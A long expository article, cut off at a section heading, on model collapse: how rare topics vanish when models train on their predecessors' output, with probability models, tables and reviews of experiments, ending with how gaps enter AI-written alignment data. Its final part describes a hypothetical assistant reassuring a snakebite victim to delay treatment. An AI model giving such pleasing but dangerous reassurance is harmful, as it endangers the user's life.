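With *np* = 5, the chance that the topic has disappeared is 0.7% after one generation, the same as the chance of missing it in a single sample. The chance rises to *e*^(−5 × 0.312), or 21%, after five generations and 42% after ten.

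| Generation | 0.5 documents expected | 5 expected | 50 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 5 | 86% | 21% | practically 0 |
| 10 | 92% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 96% | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 38% |

This formula is a close approximation. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that it gives an upper bound on the loss when every generation has exactly *n* documents. They also prove a lower bound. Together, the two bounds put the true figure for snakebites after ten generations between 41% and 42%.

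Suresh and colleagues also prove that 1 − *fₖ₋₁* lies between 1/*k* and 3/*k*, so the time to lose a topic is roughly proportional to the number of documents it starts with. The chance of loss passes 50% after 13 generations for a topic with five expected documents, about 140 generations for one with 50, and about 1,440 for one with 500. They conclude that forgetting takes a long time, which is reassuring for common words but much less so for a topic that starts with a handful of documents.

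A developer can slow the loss by drawing more documents in each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of statistical models, the sample size must grow faster than linearly across generations to keep errors from building up without limit. Suppose the snakebite developer starts with 10,000 documents and doubles the sample each generation. The topic's expected number of documents then also doubles each generation, and the branching calculation gives a 1.9% chance that the topic is ever lost. But by the tenth generation, the developer needs 5.12 million documents.

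### Why averages hide the loss

After ten generations, the expected number of snakebite documents is still five, but a given line of models has a 42% chance of having none left. If any remain, there are nearly nine on average.

Xu and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each generation estimates the spread of a bell curve from the previous generation's samples. The average squared error of the estimated variance grows without limit because a few runs have enormous errors, yet in almost every run the curve narrows towards a single point. *Context Collapse* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should examine where individual runs end up, which is more informative than the average.

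An overall measure of diversity can also miss the loss of a rare topic. One such measure, *H*, is the probability that two documents picked at random have different topics. Under the Wright–Fisher process, its expected value after *k* generations is:

expected *Hₖ* = *H*₀ · (1 − 1/*n*)*ᵏ*

With 10,000 documents per generation, the topic of snakebites has a 42% chance of disappearing within ten generations, while *H* falls by only 0.1%. *H* falls so little because it depends almost entirely on common topics, which barely change.

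### How many topics survive

The disappearance of rare material from the tail is called coverage collapse, one of several things that researchers mean by model collapse. Adding up the survival chances of all topics gives an estimate of its extent, which Suresh and colleagues prove is a lower bound:

expected number of surviving topics ≥ Σ (1 − *e*^(−*npᵢ*(1 − *fₖ₋₁*))), summed over all topics *i*

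The teacher in the earlier example spreads half of its documents over 10,000 rare topics, so each rare topic has an expected count of 0.5 in a sample of 10,000 documents. About 3,900 of these topics remain after the first generation, 1,400 after the fifth and 800 after the tenth. Most of the losses occur in the first sample. Any topic that remains after it has at least one document in 10,000, twice its original share, and is therefore less likely to disappear in the next round.

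The bounds also fitted closely when Suresh and colleagues repeatedly resampled text from Wikipedia articles. They used n-gram models, which predict each word from counts of short word sequences, and produced a million tokens per generation. The proof covers only single words, but the bounds also fitted longer sequences.

Developers may also want to know when the first topic disappears. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, found a formula for this that stays practical with many topics. Earlier exact formulas required a calculation for every possible subset of topics, which becomes hopeless beyond a few dozen. The researchers treat each topic's share as an independent quantity that changes continuously, which gives:

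P(no topic lost by generation *k*) = Π (1 − *e*^(−2*npᵢ*/*k*)), multiplied over all topics *i*

In 1,000 simulations with 100 items and a million samples per generation, the first item disappeared after 45.6 generations on average, compared with a predicted 46.4. The continuous approximation is poor when a topic starts with very few documents. For snakebites, it gives a 14% chance of loss after five generations, while the branching calculation gives 21%. The two estimates converge in later generations.

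A dataset with many rare topics loses its first one quickly. If 100 topics are each as rare as snakebites, the branching calculation gives a 49% chance that at least one is missing after one generation and a 99% chance after two.

### Where a closed loop ends

A loop that never receives outside data eventually loses every topic except one. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this total collapse and proves that it is certain. Each topic's expected share never changes, so its chance of being the last one left equals its original share. Snakebites would therefore have a 1 in 2,000 chance of being that topic.

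Their proof is about the next token after a fixed piece of text, where samples can be much smaller. In the earlier example, the first teacher completes "the rash was caused by" with measles 90% of the time, scarlet fever 9% and Kawasaki disease 1%. If each generation's data contains this phrase 50 times, their bounds put the average time until the model can name only one disease between 14 and 446 generations. That disease has a 90% chance of being measles.

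For a sample of *n* documents, the average time until only one topic remains is provably between about *n* and about *n*² generations, and simulations by Seddik and colleagues suggest that it is closer to *n*. A dataset of 10,000 documents would therefore need about 10,000 generations to reach a single topic, more than any developer will run. The spread of a bell curve shrinks on a similar timescale, according to Suresh and colleagues. A rare topic is at risk of disappearing much sooner, because its timescale depends on the small number of documents about it rather than the size of the whole dataset.

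### When selection adds to chance

The process described so far favours no topic over another. Geneticists call such random change drift, and distinguish it from selection, in which some variants have an advantage. In synthetic data, a low sampling temperature or a filter that favours familiar text selects against rare topics, and the effect compounds because every generation repeats it.

Suppose a filter reduces a snakebite document's chance of entering the next training set, so that each one leaves *s* copies on average instead of 1. The formulas become:

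*fₖ* = *e*^(*s*(*fₖ₋₁* − 1))

P(lost by generation *k*) = *e*^(−*nps*(1 − *fₖ₋₁*))

The table compares chance alone (*s* = 1) with a mild filter (*s* = 0.9) and a stronger one (*s* = 0.61). The stronger filter matches the earlier example of a selector that scores unusual answers 0.5 lower than the rest. The last column uses a temperature of 0.7 in every generation and treats the topic as a single choice between snakebites and everything else.

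| Generation | Chance alone | Mild filter | Stronger filter | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 82% |
| 5 | 21% | 33% | 79% | over 99% |
| 10 | 42% | 64% | 98% | over 99% |

Drawing more documents protects a topic much better from drift than from selection. If the developer draws 100,000 documents per generation instead of 10,000, the probability of losing snakebites by the tenth generation falls to 0.02% under chance alone and 1.2% with the mild filter, but it is still 83% with the stronger filter. Xu and colleagues similarly find that when each generation's estimate is substantially biased, the samples must grow even faster to keep the error under control.

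Selection can also move a model's output in a consistent direction, unlike drift, which is random. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, describe this with a model from animal breeding. If a breeder keeps only the tallest animals in every generation, average height rises by a nearly constant amount per generation, while the variation in height settles at a fixed level. Yoon and colleagues apply this to an image model that they repeatedly fine-tuned on its own pictures. Selection here comes from the guidance setting, which controls how closely a picture follows its prompt and works somewhat like temperature. They represent strong guidance as keeping the 5% of pictures with the most fine detail, and weak guidance as keeping the 30% with the least. With these rules, the breeding model matches the change in fine detail over six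 generations. Because they assigned a different selection rule to each setting, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

A filter can also favour rare material. Riis distinguishes publishing whatever the models typically produce from selecting text by an independent standard, such as correctness or novelty. He proves for n-gram models that publishing typical output removes any structure too long for the models to capture, while suitable selection by an independent standard preserves some of it. But a rare topic can still disappear even when the filter favours it. If snakebite documents get 1.1 copies each on average, the branching formula gives a 38% chance that the topic is eventually lost, mostly in the early generations when it has few documents.

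### What fresh data changes

An absence is temporary if later training sets include fresh data from the original source. If models stop writing about snakebites, a document about them written by a person can still enter a later training set, and the next model can learn the topic again. In genetics, a variant lost from a population can similarly return through immigration from a large population that still has it.

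Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves that the loop settles on a single point unless a constant share of the samples is fresh. With any such share, however small, the models keep fluctuating indefinitely and their long-run average matches the original source, though an individual model can still be far from that average.

Gilestro calculates how much variety remains. If each generation adds *m* fresh documents to a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about this fraction of the original source's:

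fraction of *H* kept ≈ 2*m* / (2*m* + 1)

The formula does not include the size of the inherited sample, so one fresh document per generation keeps two thirds of the diversity and ten keep 95%, whether the training set has thousands of documents or millions. Conservation biologists use a similar rule of thumb, one migrant per generation, to preserve genetic variety in small animal populations.

This rule concerns *H*, which gives little information about rare topics. A batch of *m* random real documents includes at least one about snakebites with probability 1 − *e*^(−*mp*), so ten fresh documents per generation would include one in only about 1 in 200 generations. The table extends the branching calculation to a training set of 10,000 documents, some of them fresh, after the process has reached a steady state.

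| Fresh documents per generation | Share of *H* kept | Chance that snakebites are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 94% |
| 200 | 99.7% | about 50% |
| 2,000 | 99.97% | 5% |

A developer who added ten fresh documents and monitored overall diversity would think the problem was almost solved, even though snakebites were absent most of the time. Gilestro suggests setting the number of fresh documents by the rarest item the developer refuses to lose. An item that appears in one document in 10,000 needs at least about 10,000 fresh documents per generation.

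Choosing the fresh documents by topic requires far fewer of them. In one of Gilestro's simulations, 1,000 items belonged to ten topics. When all the real data went to a single topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived, compared with 7% when the same amount covered all ten. A developer who adds one real snakebite document to every training set ensures that the topic is never absent, but must first know that it is at risk.

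Reusing the same real documents keeps their topics in the training data but, unlike collecting new documents, can't add a topic that the original collectors missed. Seddik and colleagues analyse this kind of loop, in which every generation trains on the original real dataset plus output from the latest model. They prove that later models stay close to the first one across the whole distribution if the amount of synthetic data is exponentially smaller than the amount of real data. This limit is much stricter than Gilestro's result might suggest, but it may not be necessary. It also concerns accuracy in every probability, while Gilestro asks how much variety survives.

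Old synthetic data can help too. In simulations with only ten samples per generation, Seddik and colleagues found that training on output from the last few models delayed total collapse but didn't prevent it. When they drew the samples from the original data and all earlier generations, only one of 100 runs collapsed to a single token within 500 generations. A topic missing from one generation can return from an older one if the older data is still available.

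### What real models do differently

The theory assumes that a model can produce only what appears in its training data, in exactly the same proportions. This assumption fails for neural networks because they generalize from related cases. A model trained on documents about dog bites, poisons and reptiles may give a snakebite document some probability without having seen one. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, a set of 10,000 new documents has about a 10% chance of including at least one about snakebites, so the missing topic can return.

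Gilestro tested how far small trained networks depart from the Wright–Fisher process. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, and lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts. They also kept producing items that did not belong in the data. An image network had the opposite bias: it concentrated on its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. Adding a term for each bias to the theory reproduced both results.

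When a network smooths in this way, a count of surviving topics understates the damage, because the network may still be able to produce every topic while giving some far too little probability. Gilestro therefore measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the model's, which rises whenever the model gives too little probability to something common in reality.

Content that returns after disappearing may also be less specific than it was. Riis describes this for n-gram models that use shorter word sequences when they have no data on a longer one. The words usually outlast the distinctive phrases they formed, so the text stays fluent but becomes more generic. Something similar could happen with facts. A model may be able to work out from general medical knowledge that a snakebite is an emergency, but not which antivenom a hospital stocks for a particular viper.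 If no later training data names that antivenom, the model can write about snakebites again and still get the treatment wrong.

Training can also make a language model less likely to produce words it no longer sees. Each step of next-token training raises the probability of the token that appears and lowers the others, including tokens that never appear in the new data. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of what models forget during further training to the output parameters that represent these absent tokens. In a 410-million-parameter model trained further on code, changing one setting for those parameters removed 56.2% of the forgetting. This was ordinary further training, not a loop of models training on each other's outputs, but it means developers can't rely on smoothing to protect what the data omits.

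Many developers also start each generation from the same pretrained model, which reintroduces that model's knowledge each time, much as fresh data would. The calculations for snakebites apply best when each model learns only from its predecessor.

Large models also seem to change less randomly than they would under pure drift. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly retrained eight language models on one another's text. Two runs with different random choices moved in almost exactly the same direction, whereas pure drift would have moved them in different directions. The measured change was mainly in style, so the result doesn't establish how quickly topics disappear, but it suggests that a shared bias can matter more than chance.

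The exact percentages for snakebites are therefore unlikely to hold for a large language model. They are more reliable where a network has little to generalise from. Benati and colleagues trained a small network to predict sequences of 30 arbitrary states, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. Across 100 runs with different random seeds, the first state disappeared after an average of about 311 generations, and the times closely matched their formula. Names, dates and doses are similarly arbitrary, so the theory's prediction of permanent loss is probably most accurate for them. Smoothing helps little here, and a larger synthetic sample preserves only what the previous model retained. Once every model in the line has lost such a fact, the developer has to recover it from an older file, another model or the outside world.

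## What experiments show over several generations

The theory predicts that a line of models can permanently lose a name or a dose if each model learns only from its predecessor. Researchers have tested such lines with language models since 2023. Most of these experiments measured average error, which may change little even when a model loses a lot of rare material.

### The OPT-125M experiment

The best-known test comes from Shumailov and colleagues, who posted a first version in 2023 and published it in Nature in 2024. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter language model from Meta, on Wikitext-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and fine-tuned the next model on these continuations. Their published examples run to the ninth generation.

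The models generated text by five-way beam search, a deterministic method that follows the five most probable partial texts at each step and outputs the most probable complete one. After "the rash was caused by", a model that gives measles a probability of 0.90 would normally write measles every time, and Kawasaki disease would drop out of the next training set at once. Shumailov and colleagues name chance in sampling as the main cause of collapse, but their language experiment is closer to sampling at a very low temperature in every generation, which repeatedly selects the most probable text.

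The experiment also kept using real text in later generations. The prompts came from the real articles in every generation, so they could still include the name of a rare subject after it had disappeared from the training text. The researchers also used real text to choose which version of a model to carry forward, and they note that collapse could be more pronounced in practice.

They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikitext-2 articles held back from training. For a test text of *N* tokens, where *q* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next:

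perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ log *q* ), summed over all *N* tokens

A perplexity of 34 means the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M scored 115 before fine-tuning on the real articles and 34 after.

In the first condition, later generations trained on no real data. They still learned much of the task but did worse than the first model. The paper gives the drop in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. In the second condition, each generation's training set also included a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. These models also made ten passes over their data instead of five, so the real data may not explain the whole difference.

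The text changed more than the scores did. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with revival architecture. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. To check whether such repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original experiment, because the penalty pushed the models towards worse continuations.

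Shumailov and colleagues also had the first model score the text that later models wrote. Over the generations, the first model gave a high probability to a growing share of this text, though a small part was text it would almost never have written. We would expect the shift towards likely text if rare material were disappearing. But the scores don't show which subjects, if any, the models lost, and nobody drew up a list of subjects to look for.

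### Why average perplexity can hide a lost tail

Suppose one token in 1,000 of the test text is part of a rare fact, such as the name of an antivenom, and a later model gives each of these tokens a hundredth of its former probability. The model would almost never write them. Perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(1/1000), from 34 to 34.16. If the model also raises the probability of every other token by 0.5%, perplexity returns to 34.

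In the simple theory, a model can lose a topic completely by giving it a probability of zero. Perplexity on test text that includes the topic would then be infinite, so the loss would be obvious. Neural networks almost never give a token a probability of exactly zero. They give it a very small one, and averaging over many tokens hides the effect on perplexity.

In the condition with 10% real data, a fact that appears in only one block of the original articles would be missing from nine out of ten random real samples and would have a 39% chance of never being sampled in nine generations. Perplexity could stay nearly normal even if the model lost such facts.

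Perplexity could still be useful if researchers calculated it separately for rare text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, distinguish a model's average loss over all real data from its tail risk:

tail risk = average of the loss over rare real examples only

In the antivenom example, the average loss barely moves, but the tail risk rises by log 100, or about 4.6, on the tokens concerned.

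### Eight definitions of model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 earlier papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. Many of the papers gave no explicit definition or used more than one. The right-hand column of the table applies each definition to a line of models that has stopped writing about snakebites but is otherwise fine.

| What counts as collapse | Does losing snakebites count? |
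|---|---|
| Average error on real data rises catastrophically | No |
| Average error rises at all | Only if nothing else improves enough to offset it |
| Average error keeps growing without limit | Not by itself |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | No, because the other topics still vary |
| Extra data stops reducing error at the rate expected of real data | Only indirectly |
| A whole cluster of real data disappears or blurs into another | Only if snakebites form a cluster of their own |
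| Rare real cases disappear (coverage collapse) | Yes |
| Models produce things that have no counterpart in the real data | No |

Researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same result if they define collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an image model whose error doubled by the fifth round of training on synthetic faces and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while another team looking at the same graph said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

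The definition of collapse can shift even within one paper. Shumailov and colleagues define early collapse as losing information about the tail, then prove that a repeatedly refitted bell curve moves ever further from the original on average. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the curve's centre drifts away. The tail also vanishes in the process, but its loss doesn't make the distance grow.

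They also reinterpret the OPT-125M results. In the 2023 version, perplexity rose, fell again and settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's. They conclude that no collapse occurred in the sense of unlimited error, lost clusters or a lost tail, and that only the strange new text counts as collapse, under the last definition. They seem right about unlimited error, but a plateau in average perplexity can't establish that the rare material in the tail survived.

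### Replacement and accumulation

The larger disagreement is about what happens to old data. In the early experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Schaeffer and colleagues object that developers keep their real data and add new synthetic text to it, so training sets grow. Meta's Llama models, for example, were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, then 2 trillion, then 15 trillion over three versions.

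Much of the evidence that this difference matters comes from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), a study by some of the same researchers. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, which replaced the previous data in one version of the experiment and was added to all the earlier data in the other. Every generation started from random parameters, which makes the test cleaner than starting from a pretrained model.

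With replacement, error on real test stories rose with each generation for every model at both sampling temperatures tested, 0.3 and 1.0, and it rose faster at 0.3. With accumulation, error stayed level or fell. Because the later models in the accumulation runs had also trained on more data, the researchers ran a control in which purely synthetic data replaced the old data but grew to the same size. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data explained only part of the benefit.

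A simplified version of their theory explains the three outcomes. Let *θᵢ* be a model's estimate of some quantity after *i* batches of data, and let *εᵢ* be the random error in batch *i*. With replacement, each estimate inherits the last one and adds a full new error:

*θᵢ* = *θᵢ₋₁* + *εᵢ*

With accumulation, the new batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its error counts for that much less:

*θᵢ* = *θᵢ₋₁* + *εᵢ*/*i*

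If one batch alone gives an average squared error of *c*, the total after *n* generations is *c* · *n* under replacement. Under accumulation it is *c* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *c* · π²/6, or about 1.64*c*. The control falls in between, at *c* · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*), which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the squared error in multiples of *c*.

| Generations | Replacement | Replacement with growing synthetic data | Accumulation |
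|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* strengthens results of this kind for regression and bell curves. It proves that collapse happens on average and is practically certain in individual runs, unless the amount of data grows fast enough or developers keep the old data.

Results outside language are slightly more mixed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a model that predicts the shapes of drug molecules, and its error stayed roughly constant over eight generations when data accumulated. With models that draw faces, the error rose even with accumulation, although much more slowly than with replacement. The researchers also mention an earlier experiment by another team in which quality fell quickly even though data accumulated. That experiment used a different kind of image model and a much smaller dataset. The researchers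 do not explain why its results differed from theirs.

Other researchers dispute that accumulation solves the problem. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues argue that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about the standard of comparison. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, but error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data alone. A developer with a fixed stock of real text may be unable to make that second comparison, because there is no more real text to train on.

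### What accumulation does for rare items

All these arguments are about average error. Schaeffer and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody had connected the other kinds of collapse, including loss of the tail, to how data carries over. Urn models from probability theory give a rough idea of the connection.

Suppose the pool starts with 10,000 real documents, five of them about snakebites, and each generation adds 10,000 more, with snakebite documents appearing at whatever rate the latest model produces them. The topic can't disappear from the pool because the five real documents are never removed. If only chance affects the rate, the share of snakebite documents stays at five in 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation that never exceeds about 1.8 in 10,000. If each generation's documents replace the previous ones instead, the topic has a 42% chance of disappearing within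 ten generations.

Selection still reduces the topic's share under accumulation, but more slowly than under replacement. The stronger filter from the extinction calculations cuts the topic's rate by 39% in every batch. After nine synthetic batches with this filter, the topic retains on average about 1.2% of its original share under replacement and 45% under accumulation.

A topic can also disappear from training when a developer uses only part of the pool. Suppose truncation keeps snakebites out of all nine synthetic batches. The pool has 100,000 documents, and only five of them, all real, cover snakebites. If the developer can train on only 10,000 documents and picks them at random, the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this kind of subsampling perhaps more realistic than training on everything. In experiments, the average error with subsampling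 seems to level off, but there was no proof that it does when they wrote. The next random draw may bring the topic back, but most models in the line would have little chance to learn it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' language results don't establish how well rare material survives in practice. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset at a kindergarten reading level, so the "real" data in this experiment was already synthetic and had few rare facts to lose. Their face experiment, which used the 200,000 celebrity photographs in CelebA, is more informative. When new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, the models ended up generating a single type of face. When the data accumulated instead, the faces still varied in the main ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses and accessories.

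This is direct but thin evidence that accumulation can keep average error under control while less common features disappear. The researchers judged the loss by looking at samples and did not count the glasses, though counting them would be easy.

### A shrinking share of real data

Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues tried to build a more realistic loop. They divided their real text into equal parts and trained Llama and Gemma models in six stages. At each stage after the first, the latest model rewrote the entire previous training set, and the researchers added one new part of real text. The share of real text therefore fell from all of the data at the first stage to half at the second and about a sixth at the last.

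The researchers describe this setup as accumulation, and the total amount of data does grow. For old facts, though, it is closer to replacement, because the model rewrites the old real text at every stage. If a rewrite drops a detail, that part of the data loses it, and the detail returns only if the new real text happens to include it. Even so, the researchers could not reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages.

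Their test of retained knowledge comes closer than perplexity does to measuring what a model is missing. For each paragraph of the training text, they wrote five questions, each with a true continuation and a false one, and checked which of the two the model considered more likely. If successive models forgot the facts, their accuracy would drift towards 50%, the score for guessing. The final score is the accuracy over all questions, so a fact from one obscure article counts the same as one that recurs throughout the corpus. Scoring rare facts separately would make this a test of coverage collapse.

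A model can also pass the test on a fact it would almost never write. For example, it passes if it gives the right antivenom a probability of 0.0002 and the wrong one 0.0001. The next generation learns from what this model writes, so the fact can be missing from that generation's training data even though this model passed.

The researchers' remedy, truncated cross-entropy, changes which tokens a model learns from. Ordinary training adds up the loss over every token, but this method sets the loss to zero wherever the model already gives the correct token a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Models are especially confident about text they wrote themselves, so the method reduces the influence of the most predictable synthetic text and gives the rest more influence on training. The researchers report that models could train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance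 collapsed.

*AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same method and the same figure. The method seems a sensible way to slow the decline, but it can only redistribute attention among the tokens in the dataset, so it cannot help with a subject that has already dropped out.

### How far one real data point goes

King's College London announced in a 2026 press statement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'*, that even one data point from the outside world prevents model collapse "in all cases". Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) are more cautious in *Lost in Retraining*, the research behind the announcement. They write that one point "may be sufficient" and that the outcome depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The university also says in its statement that the team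 has not yet tested the idea on neural networks.

They studied exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution. In each round, a model generates *M* examples, *m* more come from outside, and the next model fits the combined set. Without outside data, the line always ends in a state where nothing varies any more. With it, the models keep fluctuating, and for large *M* the long-run probability of finding the line at parameters *θ* is proportional to:

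exp( −2*m* · KL(*q*, *θ*) )

Here KL(*q*, *θ*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outside source *q* and the model. *M* doesn't appear in the formula, so a single outside example per round keeps its influence however much synthetic data is added. This is surprising because in ordinary statistics one example among millions has a negligible effect.

Outside examples do much less for rare items. Jangjoo and colleagues solve the case of a Poisson distribution, where the model learns only how often something happens on average. If the true rate is *r* and each round includes *m* outside examples, the model's rate settles into a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2*mr*. Suppose each round includes one outside document. For something that a document mentions five times on average, the shape is 10, and the model's rate typically stays within about a third of the true rate. If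 snakebites come up only once in 20 documents, the shape is 0.1, and the model's rate is below a hundredth of the true rate about 53% of the time. The line of models has not collapsed in the researchers' sense, because snakebites can always return, but at any given time the model would probably have almost nothing to write about them.

This agrees with the calculation from genetics, in which one fresh document per generation preserves most overall diversity but few of the rare topics. The calculation assumes that each model samples from its own probabilities without distortion. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning (2024)* proves that when low-temperature sampling favours likely outputs in every round, a single output eventually dominates in almost every case. According to the paper, this still holds when a limited amount of outside data enters each round.

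### Several models trained on their pooled output

In most of these experiments each model has one predecessor, whereas text on the web comes from many models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs? (2025)* studies models that unintentionally train on one another's data, and notes that little research had examined the long-term effects of doing this deliberately.

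Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of models trained on its own output degrades less than a single model does. They randomly divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikitext-2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small pretrained model. Each copy trained on its own portion and generated an equal amount of text. They then pooled and shuffled all the output, divided it equally among the models again, and repeated the process for ten rounds. They ran the experiment with OPT-125M and again with the similarly sized GPT-2.

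The single model had the lowest perplexity at first, because it trained on all the real data rather than a share of it, but it got worse quickly. The group of 16 began badly and improved. A group of four did best on average over all ten rounds, in both the OPT and GPT-2 families. A single model did best only over the first three rounds with OPT and the first two with GPT-2. When the researchers extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

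The difference was greater with larger models. With a 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best number of models over ten rounds was 16, partly because the larger model got worse faster when it trained alone. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text lowered perplexity, most for the single model, but hardly changed the best number of models. Higher sampling temperatures hardly changed it either.

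Hodel and West attribute this to how informative a dataset is for a particular model. A model that trains on its own output learns little new and repeats its own mistakes, while the output of a model with different training data may correct them. Their design confounds this with a second effect, because each model in the group of 16 trains on only about 50,000 tokens per round and so has less bad data to learn from and less opportunity to move away from its pretrained starting point. The researchers accept that the smaller portions help in later rounds, but their additional tests indicate that neither portion size nor the number of models fully explains the result.

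The models were tiny by current standards, and in the main experiment they generated text with five-way beam search, as in the OPT-125M study. Giving each model a random portion of Wikipedia is also an artificial way to make them differ. Since commercial models often give similar answers, adding another may contribute less than adding a model did here.

The experiment measures perplexity averaged over the test text and then over the models. This average doesn't show whether the group preserves rare material, because a topic can survive in the pool even if most models lack it. If the original text has one passage about snakebites, only one of the 16 models trains on it in the first round, but the pool keeps the topic as long as that model writes about it. Mean perplexity may also be low even if no model writes about snakebites. To measure coverage, the researchers would have to search the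 pooled text for the topic after each round.

### Losses in particular groups and cases

Both sides of the dispute take the loss of rare material seriously. Shumailov and colleagues warn that improbable events are often the ones relevant to marginalised groups. Schaeffer and colleagues expect average error to stay under control, but forecast that models will lose some of the tail of the real data, although it is unclear how much and how fast. They add that the harm often falls on minorities. These are reasons to measure what happens to particular people's data, which neither Wikitext perplexity nor average error on children's stories captures. A stable average could also coexist with a large loss of rare findings on medical scans or of languages with few speakers.

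Xie and Hu list signs of collapse that developers could monitor, including a falling number of distinct phrases and worse performance on rare names. Performance on rare names is the more direct test for a blind spot, provided developers choose the names before the loop begins. A list taken from a later model's output would omit the names that had disappeared.

Image experiments come closer, because a classifier can sort thousands of pictures into classes. Ferbach and colleagues tracked each class's share of the images in their selection experiment, and the shares became unequal unless they added real images in every round. The classes started out equally common, so the experiment shows how a loop can create a minority but is less informative about what happens to an existing one.

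The table sorts the experiments by their evidence on rare cases and groups. It includes the small network that Benati and colleagues retrained on its own sequences, because they recorded when the first item disappeared.

| Experiment | Average result | Rare cases or groups |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, replacement | Error rises quickly | Amplification: one type of face remains |
| Image classes, selected synthetic images only | Selector's score rises | Amplification: class shares become more unequal |
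| Sequences of 30 arbitrary states, replacement | Not the focus | Amplification: first state gone after about 311 generations on average |
| Faces, accumulation | Error rises slowly | Probable amplification: glasses and accessories seem to vanish, but nobody counted them |
| Image classes, with real images in every round | Selector's score rises | Stable: class shares stay roughly even |
| Llama and Gemma, shrinking real share | Collapse not reliable before six stages | Retention of facts tested, with rare and common facts in one score |
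| OPT-125M, no real data after the first generation | Perplexity worse than the first model's | Not measured |
| OPT-125M, 10% real data | Perplexity slightly worse | Not measured |
| Children's stories, replacement | Error rises | Not measured |
| Children's stories, accumulation | Error level or falling | Not measured |
| 1 to 16 models on pooled output | Four models best over ten rounds | Not measured |

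## How gaps enter AI-written alignment data

Models also write much of the alignment data that teaches other models how to behave. This data includes examples of good answers to difficult requests and judgements about which of two answers is better. The student model has usually learned the relevant facts in pretraining, so a gap in alignment data mostly affects whether it uses those facts when they matter.

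Suppose a walker tells an assistant that a snake bit her ankle an hour ago, that it barely hurts and that she would rather not go to hospital. The assistant replies warmly that most bites are harmless and suggests waiting until morning. This advice could kill her, because some venomous bites hurt very little at first but can stop a person's breathing hours later. The answer is polite and breaks no law, and none of the developer's written principles for the assistant covers reassurance that delays treatment.

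The best-known method for making alignment data with a model is Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human judgements about harm with those of a model applying a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, then criticises each answer against a principle and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns from the rewritten answers. Next, a judge (a model that scores or compares answers) picks the better of two answers from this new model. A preference model learns from the judge's choices to score any answer, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to score highly.

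In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic described a newer version of the method that replaces the list of separate principles with a long document explaining the company's reasons. Claude, the company's assistant, uses this document to write conversations to which the document might be relevant, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. These outputs correspond to the prompts, revisions and preference labels in the 2022 pipeline. Anthropic gave many more figures for the 2022 pipeline, so it is easier to work out where a gap would enter that one.

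### Questions that never meet a principle

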